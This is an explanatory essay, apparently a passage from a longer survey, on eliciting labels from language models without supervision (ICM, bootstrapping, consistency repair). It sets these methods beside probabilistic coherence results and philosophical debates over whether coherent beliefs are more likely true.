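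### How far simpler methods get

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested which parts of ICM matter. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and gold labels each method closes:

share of gap = (method − no examples) / (gold labels − no examples)

Prompts containing a few examples with *random* labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. Random labels don't indicate which answers are correct, but the examples clarify the task and the expected answer format. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example brought the model within a point of its score with gold labels. On GSM8K, the model scored about 61% with random labels and about 68% with gold labels.

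A method called *bootstrapping* closed much of what remained. The model first answers questions without examples, then repeatedly labels new questions using some of its earlier answers as examples. With a consistency repair after each round, bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. The method never computes mutual predictability, although using old labels to choose new ones may increase it indirectly. It also picks equal numbers of "true" and "false" answers as examples, which helps keep the model from giving every question the same label but assumes a roughly balanced dataset.

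To test training on repaired answers directly, Shrivastava and colleagues had the model answer questions without examples, made each group of answers consistent with its most confident one, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They repeated this with the updated model on successive batches of questions. This worked almost as well as training on gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA, even with the leaking rule. A simple repair can therefore be enough on some tasks, which makes logic look more important than it does in Wen and colleagues' own tests. In an online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who had mentored follow-up work increasingly doubted that mutual predictability was essential, and another who was replicating the method thought consistency mattered much more.

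These results come from training sets of roughly 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, gold labels improved accuracy by about 10 more points. The simpler methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training sets teach a model new things, while its own labels can only bring out what it already knows. They didn't test ICM on the larger sets.

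They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and original settings, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labeled all 256 examples. Someone without gold labels wouldn't know when to stop. The search is also slow, because each round recomputes the probability of every label so far. Labeling n examples takes at least n²/2 runs of the model, or about 3.3 million for 2,560 examples. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, bootstrapped labels are often about as accurate as ICM's and take much less compute.

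Other teams have had more success with ICM. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied it to everyday moral judgments and matched human labels at least 81% of the time with each of four models. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human ones. Results were weakest when the models compared how pleasant two outcomes are. On that task, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose only from 52% to 60%. Accuracy here means agreement with the annotators' moral views.

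### When equally accurate labels train differently

ICM's success might have little to do with coherence if a model can do well despite some wrong labels. To check this, Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had errors placed at random. When they put each set in prompts, the model always did substantially better with ICM's labels. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. ICM's errors may also fall mostly on examples the model would get wrong anyway, whereas random errors contradict correct answers it would otherwise give.

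Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran a similar comparison on opinions. They used ICM to predict how people in a given country or political group would answer survey questions, then put the predictions in a prompt as examples, without retraining any model. The gold label was the group's most common answer.

| Examples in the prompt | Opinions by country (%) | Opinions by US political group (%) |
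|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| ICM labels | 71.7 | 81.9 |
| Gold labels | 71.2 | 81.0 |

Mahbub and colleagues then altered ICM's labels at random until they were less coherent but equally accurate. This lowered the results in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, though the size of the effect is less clear. According to the paper's text, the loss was about eight points on both surveys, and accuracy by country fell back to the level without examples. But the detailed results for the country survey show 67.0% accuracy, a loss of 4.7 points and still 3.1 points above that level.

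Both comparisons suggest that coherent labels make better examples than scattered ones of the same accuracy. They don't show that coherent labels are more accurate, because the researchers held accuracy fixed. For someone repairing answers before training, they also suggest that counting good and bad flips isn't enough, since the same number of errors can do more or less harm depending on which answers are wrong.

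Mahbub and colleagues also found that a higher coherence score can come with lower accuracy. For Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, where ICM had done worst, they fixed four labels per country to the true survey answers and ran the search again. The coherence score fell, but test accuracy rose, by 33 points for Nigeria. Part of the rise may be chance, because the team chose the three countries for their poor results, but that wouldn't explain why coherence fell as accuracy rose.

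### What the search can't find

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and labeled that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. Labels based on the sun would have been consistent and predictable, but nothing in the search favored them over labels based on some other quality.

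ICM can therefore find only a concept that the model already has and that the task makes salient. That concept may not be truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that prominent features other than truth misled every method it studied.

A model also needs enough knowledge. In Mahbub and colleagues' tests, OLMo-3-7B, the weakest of six models, did worse on three of four datasets with ICM's examples.

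### A theory of coherence optimization

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = Σ log₂ p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

χ conditions each answer only on the answers before it, whereas ICM conditions each answer on all the others. If the model's probabilities obey the chain rule, the order doesn't matter and χ is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. The most coherent set of answers is then the one with the highest joint probability under the model. A MaxSAT solver with log-odds weights also searches for the most probable set, but it treats the answers as independent and needs explicit rules to link them. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, the links come from the model's probabilities.

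In their example, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is the most popular sauce for burgers and ketchup is the most popular for fries, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people combine those two. Choosing each answer separately gives mustard and ketchup, while the most coherent pair is mayonnaise for both.

Coherence in this sense can distinguish between labelings that mutual predictability can't. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to two statements both being true and 0.1 to both being false. Each statement's label makes the other's certain, so both labelings have a mutual predictability of zero, the highest possible value, but coherence favours "both true" by nine to one.

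Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence limits how misleading a small set of gold labels can be. Suppose a set of answers agrees with some share of N randomly chosen gold labels. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy on all the questions differs from that share by at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

More coherent answers have a χ closer to zero, which makes the limit tighter, but it can still be very loose. For 1,000 answers that each have a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, and 500 gold labels, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the two accuracies are within 56 percentage points of each other, and it gives no guarantee without gold labels.

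Another theorem shows that the best model for measuring coherence is the one whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that produced the true answers. "Best" means that it maximizes a lower bound on accuracy in very unlucky cases. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available because it has learned from the largest sample of text. They caution that a method with the best lower bound can still do worse than others in practice, and they haven't compared coherence with the alternatives.

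Neither theorem explains why ICM works without gold labels. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a pretrained model has already learned many correct answers, so making new answers coherent with what it has learned should have much the same effect as fitting gold labels directly. They give an informal argument but no proof. The theory also assumes that the order of examples doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of prompts and fine-tuning.

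Qiu and colleagues' experiments are small. In one, a model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K questions in view of its other answers. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run, which can only be identified with gold labels, averaged 45.9% and came roughly halfway through. Further revision therefore often made the answers worse, and they suggest that the later rounds may have pushed coherence too far.

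In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of related mathematics problems. A very small model gave the wrong solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it scored each solution on its own. When Qiu and colleagues measured how much the solutions in a group helped predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. This is evidence that coherence can reveal errors that a judge misses in a single answer. However, GPT-5 wrote these errors on request, and a model's ordinary mistakes may look different.

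One objection is that the search could settle on a coherent but false set of beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model would assign most such sets a low probability because they contradict its training data. This protection is weaker against falsehoods that are common in that data. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether the data determines a single best set of beliefs.

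## When should consistent labels be more accurate?

No theorem guarantees that searching for coherent labels will find true ones. But one can calculate exactly how much consistency helps for the smallest possible set, a statement and its negation.

Suppose a model judges "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is not a plant", and each answer is wrong with probability 0.2. The answers are consistent if both are right or both are wrong. If the errors are independent, both answers are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They contradict each other in the other 32% of cases. A researcher who keeps only the consistent pairs gets labels that are 0.64 / 0.68 = 94.1% accurate.

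Independence is a generous assumption, because a model that has learned a false fact will probably repeat it in both forms. Let ε be the error rate and c the share of pairs in which a single outcome decides both answers. In the remaining pairs, errors are independent. Then

both right = c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)²

both wrong = cε + (1 − c)ε²

accuracy of consistent pairs = both right / (both right + both wrong)

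With an error rate of 0.2, this gives:

| Pairs that share one outcome | Both right | Both wrong | Contradictory | Accuracy of consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94.1% |
| Half | 72% | 12% | 16% | 85.7% |
| All | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80.0% |

Filtering works because a contradictory pair always contains one right answer and one wrong one. Those pairs are 50% accurate, so removing them raises the average of the rest if the model is right more than half the time. If v is the share of contradictory pairs, the gain in accuracy is

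v(½ − ε) / (1 − v)

Filtering doesn't improve accuracy if there are no contradictions to remove, and it lowers accuracy if the model is usually wrong. For example, if errors are independent and the error rate is 60%, filtering lowers accuracy from 40% to 31%.

Suppose the program instead flips one answer in each contradictory pair, and q is the chance that the flipped answer was incorrect. Accuracy becomes 1 − ε + v(q − ½), so choosing at random (q = ½) changes nothing on average. About 72% of ConCoRD's flips on *BeliefBank* corrected a wrong answer. At that rate, flipping would raise accuracy from 80% to 87% in the top row of the table and leave it unchanged in the bottom row.

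### What a contradiction proves

Each contradictory negation pair contains exactly one error, so if a fraction v of the pairs are contradictory, at least v/2 of all the answers must be wrong, even without gold labels to check them against. For example, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs, so at least 196 of its 960 answers, or 20%, were wrong.

Consistent answers have no matching upper limit on error. The full error rate is v/2 plus the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong, and that share could be anything from 0 to 1 − v. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, describes the same asymmetry between two experts. They can't both be fully correct if they disagree, but they could have any level of accuracy if they agree completely.

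Counting a classifier's answers doesn't help much either. In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, a classifier sorts ten items into two categories. There are 286 possible combinations of how many items truly belong to each category and how many of those it gets right. If it chose the first category four times and the second six times, only 35 combinations remain, but they still range from no correct answers to ten.

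If the rules are true, a violated entailment or exclusion also proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong. One error can cause several violations, as "a pine is a vertebrate" did by conflicting with both "plant" and "tree", so there can be more violations than errors. The number of errors is at least the smallest number of flips that would make the whole set consistent, which is one for the pine.

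Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for errors this way in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that no human can grade. Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning, so the engine should rate both versions equally. It rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The two ratings differed by more than 0.1 for 6.1% of the 200,000 positions tested, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. At least one rating in each of these pairs was wrong, but the check doesn't show which. When Fluri and colleagues searched for inconsistent positions with a genetic algorithm, they found up to nine times as many failures as with random positions.

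If the errors were independent, the violation rate would be 2ε(1 − ε), which would allow a stronger conclusion. A violation rate of 0.32 would mean an error rate of either 0.2 or 0.8, and if we knew that the model was better than chance, we could conclude that it was 0.2. Platanios (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, shows how to calculate the error rates of several classifiers exactly from how often they agree, if their errors are independent. With weaker assumptions, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies on two datasets. A later paper with the same title, by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), adds logical constraints such as mutual exclusion.

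Shared errors make a language model look more accurate than it is. If the two answers in half the pairs are always right or wrong together, the violation rate falls to 0.16. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would then estimate the error rate at 8.8%, when it is 20%.

### A repair that makes the labels worse

Suppose a model accepts "a whale is a fish" with confidence 0.8, "a whale has gills" with 0.6 and "a whale is a mammal" with 0.7. There are two rules, each with a weight of 1.0: nothing is both a fish and a mammal, and a fish has gills. Both rules are true enough, and only the last answer is correct. The cheapest labelings are:

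| Fish | Gills | Mammal | Total cost | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | **0.7** | 0 of 3 |
| false | true | true | 0.8 | 2 of 3 |
| true | true | true | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| false | false | true | 1.4 | 3 of 3 |

The solver flips "mammal", which makes the set consistent but lowers accuracy from one correct label in three to none. With log-odds weights, the solver chooses the most probable consistent labeling, assuming the labels are independent, and it still flips "mammal". Dropping "mammal" instead of flipping it would leave two false labels.

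More evidence can reverse the result. Suppose the model also labels "a whale produces milk" true with confidence 0.9, and two more rules with a weight of 1.0 state that anything that produces milk is a mammal and that no mammal has gills. Keeping "fish" now carries a penalty of at least 1.6, because the solver has to reject both "mammal" and "milk". Rejecting "fish" and "gills" carries a penalty of 1.4 and makes all four labels correct. But if the confidence in "milk" were only 0.6, the penalty for keeping "fish" would be 1.3, and the solver would again choose the labeling in which all four labels are wrong.

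A repair therefore helps when the correct answers outweigh the false ones they conflict with. The model's average accuracy isn't enough to predict this, because a model can be right about most animals and still be more confident in its mistakes about whales than in the correct answers they contradict.

### Probabilities come with a guarantee

Results in statistics and philosophy prove that removing incoherence from a set of probabilities always improves accuracy. They don't contradict the whale example, which concerns true/false labels. In this literature, "coherent" has a narrower meaning than mutual support. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to one.

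The usual measure of accuracy is squared error. A statement with probability p adds (1 − p)² to the total if it is true and p² if it is false. Imel and Qi's averaging method moves the probabilities of a statement and its negation to the nearest coherent pair, for example from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4.

| Probabilities | Squared error if the statement is true | Squared error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
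| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The error falls by 0.02 either way, so the correction reduces error even when no one knows whether the statement is true. In general, the error falls by d²/2, where d is the difference between one and the sum of the two probabilities. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives an equivalent formula.

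The reason is geometric. If we plot the two probabilities as a point, the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), where the statement is true, to (0, 1), where it is false. The shortest path from (0.7, 0.5) to that line meets it at a right angle at (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving to this new point reduces the squared distance to each end of the line by 0.02.

Bruno de Finetti began this line of work with squared error. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, used the idea to argue that people should obey the laws of probability for the sake of accuracy. The standard argument at the time was that incoherent people would accept bets certain to lose money, which Joyce considered a practical reason rather than one about truth.

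*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended the result to all continuous *proper* scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Squared error is proper, but absolute error is not, because someone who believes that an event has a 60% chance can lower their expected absolute error by reporting 65%. The paper proves that, under any continuous proper rule, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better whatever happens, and that this is never true of a coherent forecast. The proof assumes that the total score is the sum of a separate penalty for each statement, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that much weaker conditions are enough.

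The result covers entailment as well as negation. In one of Predd and colleagues' examples, one event entails another, but the forecast gives the first a probability of 0.95 and the second only 0.55. The nearest coherent forecast gives both 0.75.

| What happens | Error before | Error after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Only the second | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
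| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The squared distance between the two forecasts is 0.08, which is the smallest possible improvement. In the middle row, the correction helps more because the original forecast had the two events the wrong way round.

The nearest consistent forecast depends on the scoring rule. Language models usually train on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. For that rule, the correction should shift the log-odds of both probabilities by the same amount, according to Hess and Levine's formulas. This turns 0.7 and 0.5 into about 0.604 and 0.396 and lowers the penalty by about 0.043, whichever of the two statements is true.

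All of this assumes that the rules are true. If a model gave "some birds can fly" and "some birds can't fly" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, a program that wrongly treated them as opposites would change these to 0.55 and 0.45, and the squared error would rise from 0.05 to about 0.51. The guarantee also compares a forecast only with its own corrected version. A model that gives a true statement a probability of 0 and its negation a probability of 1 is coherent but has the largest possible error.

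### Why labels lose the guarantee

The proof requires the set of allowed forecasts to be *convex*, meaning that any point on a straight line between two allowed forecasts is also allowed. Coherent probabilities form a convex set, but consistent labels don't, because a statement and its negation can only be labeled (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the points between those two aren't allowed.

Suppose a model accepts both a statement and its negation, which is the point (1, 1). One label is wrong, so the squared error is 1. Moving to (1, 0) changes the error to 0 if the statement is true and 2 if it is false. Moving to (½, ½) would lower the error to ½ in either case, but only by expressing doubt, which a true/false label can't do.

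The whale example shows both effects. If we read the model's confidences as probabilities, 0.8 for "fish", 0.6 for "gills" and 0.7 for "mammal", the nearest coherent values are 0.55, 0.6 and 0.45. The squared error falls from 1.09 to 0.965, as the theorem requires. Rounding these values gives the solver's answer, with "fish" and "gills" true and "mammal" false, and all three labels are wrong.

A researcher could train on the corrected probabilities without rounding them, but not every kind of soft label has the guarantee. Posterior regularization with a hard constraint changes 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 if it treats the two answers as independent. If the statement is false, this raises the squared error from 0.74 to 0.98. These soft labels are better on average when the original probabilities are accurate and the errors are independent, but they can be worse in a particular case. For both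 kinds, the theorem applies only to the labels, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on them will improve.

### How large the gain is

The guaranteed gain depends on the square of the gap, so it is tiny for small inconsistencies. Qwen3.8-27B's average gap of 0.293 is large, but it guarantees a reduction in squared error of only about 0.043 per pair on average. For comparison, a model that gave every statement a probability of 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.5 per pair.

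The gain also applies to the set as a whole, and the error on a single statement can rise. Suppose a model gives a true statement probability 0.7 and its negation 0.5. Correction raises the error on the statement from 0.09 to 0.16 and lowers the error on the negation from 0.25 to 0.16. This may explain why Imel and Qi's averaging method beat the better of the two original wordings for only one model in three. The average must do better than the two wordings do on average, but it won't necessarily beat the better one.

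In an experiment on human forecasts reported in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, college students estimated the chances of simple and complex weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, and replacing them with the nearest coherent estimates reliably improved accuracy, measured by squared error.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, tested the correction on five sets of forecasts about shares, the economy, two basketball games, and house prices and pollution in Houston. Each person gave probabilities for 34 events, 24 of them combinations such as "A and B" or "A or not B". They corrected each person's forecasts separately. Besides squared error, they measured *slope*, the average probability a person gave to events that happened minus the average for events that didn't. A higher slope is better,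 but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the correction will raise it.

| Forecasts | People | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 47 | 0.309 → 0.273 | 0.064 → 0.109 |
| Economy | 31 | 0.243 → 0.220 | 0.153 → 0.172 |
| Basketball, game 1 | 29 | 0.239 → 0.205 | 0.140 → 0.186 |
| Basketball, game 2 | 36 | 0.228 → 0.207 | 0.141 → 0.169 |
| Houston | 17 | 0.318 → 0.257 | 0.129 → 0.210 |

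The squared error fell by 9% to 19%. The increases in slope are better evidence that logic added something, because they mean the corrected forecasts separated true events from false ones more clearly. The combined events probably contributed to this, since an estimate for "A and B" contains information about A. Still, answering 50% to every question would have given a squared error of 0.25, which is better than the corrected forecasts about shares and Houston.

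Error can also fall substantially for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British analysts a description of a fictitious person and asked for the probability that he belonged to each of four tribes. The four probabilities should have summed to 1, but the sum averaged 1.54 in one group and 1.77 in the group that used a standard technique for comparing hypotheses. Moving each analyst's answers to the nearest set that summed to 1 cut the mean absolute error from 0.23 to 0.15. The same correction cut the error of randomly generated numbers by almost the same proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21.

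Most of that improvement came from making the numbers smaller. In one of Mandel and colleagues' examples, the correction changes 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. It subtracts 0.05 from each, so the most likely tribe stays the same, and the correction doesn't help someone who wants to label each person with a tribe. The study also measured error against a calculated answer that treated the clues as independent, rather than against real events.

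Coherence can also be used to give more weight to people whose answers are more coherent. This slightly lowered accuracy for the British analysts, although *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) cites earlier research in which it helped. Studies also differ on whether more coherent people are more accurate. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) cites recent evidence that they tend to be. However, *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) describes experimental support for theories in which accurate judgments need not be coherent.

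*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested a similar correction on language models' forecasts of real events. Its ArbitrageForecaster adjusts a model's probabilities to remove inconsistencies that a gambler could exploit for a guaranteed profit. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the correction, and repeating the adjustment made them more consistent still. They didn't become reliably more accurate about what happened, or more consistent on other rules. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a lower total penalty across all the linked questions, even though the forecast for any one of them can get worse.

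## What does epistemology say about coherence and truth?

Philosophers have long argued about whether beliefs that support one another are more likely to be true. This question about evidence belongs to the coherence theory of justification, which is separate from the coherence theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines the latter as the view that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. If that set were the model's own answers, coherent labels would be true by definition. On the rival correspondence theory, "a pine is a plant" is true because of what pines are like. Anyone who checks repaired labels against gold labels assumes something like the correspondence theory.

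According to the coherence theory of *justification*, or coherentism, people have good reason to hold a belief because of how well their beliefs fit together, not because the belief rests on a foundation of certain truths. Laurence BonJour defended this view in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) but kept the correspondence theory of truth. He therefore had to show that coherence leads to truth, as Lindberg (1993) points out in *The Concept of a Metajustification in the Epistemology of Laurence BonJour*.

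BonJour meant more by coherence than consistency. A system of beliefs becomes more coherent as more and stronger inferences connect its beliefs. It becomes less coherent if it splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. A thousand unrelated labels could be consistent and still have little coherence in this sense.

### Why lasting coherence might need explaining

People constantly acquire beliefs that they haven't inferred from anything, such as the belief that a red book is on the desk, which BonJour called "cognitively spontaneous". Any of these beliefs could contradict what the person already believes. If a system of beliefs stays coherent for a long time while receiving such input, BonJour thought the best explanation was that the beliefs roughly match the world that causes the input. Golovko (2024) notes in *Metajustification, and necessity to reflect objective reality*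 that coherence at a single moment isn't enough for this argument.

The argument gives little support to labels that a solver has just repaired. They are consistent because the solver removed the contradictions, which it would have done regardless of the facts about pines. Agreement that existed before the repair is better evidence, because the solver didn't produce it.

Coherentism faces two old objections. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it is unclear why it should reveal anything about the world outside them. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system there could be others that are just as coherent but incompatible with it. The pine statements are a small example of this, since they have four consistent labelings and only one is correct.

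Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour required a system to include spontaneous beliefs that are likely to be true according to the system itself. He later conceded that the objection returns, because rival systems can meet the same requirement with their own spontaneous beliefs. *Coherentism*, a later discussion of his work, reports that he had abandoned the approach by 1999.

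Some coherentists have described procedures much like the repair of a model's answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Nicholas Rescher proposed in 1973 to find the largest consistent subsets of a set of conflicting claims and accept the most plausible one. Paul Thagard's theory divides claims into accepted and rejected so as to satisfy as many constraints as possible, which is close to MaxSAT. Thagard also gives reports of observations some acceptability of their own, much as a solver weights each answer by the model's confidence in it.

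### Lewis's agreeing witnesses

In 1946, C. I. Lewis raised the question of how credible individual reports must be initially for their coherence to support their truth. He imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence, but together they can make the story very probable.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, and each witness asserts it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, every report multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7.

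| Agreeing reports | Probability of the claim | If each report is equally likely either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

The calculation requires the reports to be independent once we know whether the claim is true. If witnesses agreed on their story beforehand, the reports after the first add no evidence. Answers from one language model share training data and weights, so they may resemble a rehearsed story much more than separate testimony.

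Lewis thought agreement between witnesses was striking because a false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories. Suppose two witnesses each pick one culprit from 1,000 equally likely suspects. Each is right 20% of the time and otherwise picks an innocent suspect at random. If they name the same person, that person is about 98% likely to be guilty, because two mistaken witnesses would rarely pick the same suspect. Agreement between true/false labels is weaker evidence, because two wrong labels for the same statement always match.

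BonJour used the same example but claimed that witnesses need no initial credibility, as long as they are independent. Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that this was wrong, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. If a report alone doesn't change the probability of a claim, the report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Two independent reports of this kind are also equally likely either way, so their agreement doesn't change the probability either, as the last column of the table shows. On these assumptions, coherence can only strengthen support that already exists.

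Defenders of BonJour have questioned the assumptions. William Roche reads him as saying only that each report by itself gives the claim a probability of 0.5. But if the prior was 0.1, a report that raises it to 0.5 is strong evidence, and a second one would raise it to 0.9.

Huemer later changed his mind and proposed weaker conditions. On his new definition, a report has no credibility of its own if it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged when the other witness doesn't confirm it. This holds for witnesses who assert a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, because one report and one missing report cancel out. Their agreement is evidence for the claim, but by the usual definition each witness was already credible on their own. Huemer's reply therefore defends BonJour's claim mainly by redefining "no credibility".

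### Can a set become more coherent and less likely to be true?

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a set of beliefs can become more coherent without becoming more likely to be true. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* illustrates their argument with a bird called Tweety. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" explains why Tweety cannot fly and makes the set more coherent. But all three statements can't be more probable together than the original two, because the added statement could also be false.

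Whether coherence rises depends on the measure. Tomoji Shogenji divides the probability that all the statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities, so a value above 1 means that they are true together more often than they would be if they were independent. The overlap measure, which Olsson and David Glass proposed independently, divides the same joint probability by the probability that at least one statement is true. Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals, of which 200 are birds and 700 can't fly. Twenty are flightless birds, and 15 of those are penguins.

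| Measure | Bird, cannot fly | Bird, cannot fly, penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Shogenji's coherence | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| Overlap | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Probability that all are true, before any reports | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Probability that all are true, given the reports | 5.6% | 10.4% |

One reply to Klein and Warfield is that they compare sets of different sizes, which puts the larger set at a disadvantage whether or not it is coherent. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that people apply coherence to statements that someone has asserted or believes, so the relevant probability takes those assertions and beliefs into account. The last row illustrates their reply.

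If the sources are independent and equally reliable, there is a simple formula for it. Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the statements are false. Let x be the chance that a source asserts a false statement divided by the chance that it asserts a true one. Then

P(all true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …)

The last row uses sources like Lewis's witnesses, with x = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The report that Tweety is a penguin makes the other two reports credible enough to outweigh the extra risk of error.

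### The impossibility results

The reply shows that coherence and probability can rise together, but not that they always do. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a proof in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee it. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006), they present the result as a conflict among four assumptions:

- *Separability*: other things being equal, more coherent information deserves more confidence.
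- *Holism*: coherence applies to sets of statements, not just to single ones.
- *Ordering*: it is possible to rank any two sets by coherence.
- *Probabilism*: coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements and their combinations.

Their proof uses two sets of three statements. Each set has a 5% chance of being entirely true before any source reports, and the sources are independent and equally reliable.

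| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one statement false, before the reports | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, given fairly reliable reports (x = 0.1) | 61% | 65% |
| All true, given less reliable reports (x = 0.5) | 17% | 15% |

When sources are reliable, the main danger is that one statement is false, which is more common in set A. Less reliable sources are more likely to make two false reports, which counts against set B. A measure that ranks A as more coherent therefore fails for reliable sources, and one that ranks B higher fails for less reliable sources. The ranking can't change with the sources because the measure depends only on the statements.

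Olsson's proof, in *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005), needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. Each witness has a probability r of being completely reliable. An unreliable witness asserts the claim with probability h, its prior probability, whether or not it is true. Given both reports, the probability of the claim is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

| Prior probability of the claim | After both reports, r = 0.5 | After both reports, r = 0.1 |
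|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 45% |

When r is 0.5, the less likely claim ends up more probable, because unreliable witnesses would seldom agree on it by chance. When r is 0.1, the order reverses. A measure that assigns the two cases different degrees of coherence will therefore be wrong for one of these values of r. The overlap measure avoids the problem by giving every case of perfect agreement the value 1, but it can't help anyone decide which agreement to trust. Olsson points out that a measure could avoid Bovens and Hartmann's example in the same way, by rating A and B as equally coherent.

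Critics have mostly attacked the "other things being equal" clause. Bovens and Hartmann hold the reliability of the sources and the prior probability of the whole set fixed, whereas Olsson lets the prior vary. Schupbach argues in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism* (2007) that other plausible conditions avoid Bovens and Hartmann's result. But holding enough fixed would make more coherent sets more probable by definition. Bovens and Hartmann would give up Ordering, because some sets may not be comparable.

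Others accept the proofs but defend a weaker link between coherence and truth. Staffan Angere's computer simulations, described in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, suggest that by almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent of two sets is usually also the more probable. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a new measure and report that it tracks truth better than its rivals. They argue that coherence is probably the best guide available when there is no more direct evidence, which is the position of a researcher without gold labels.

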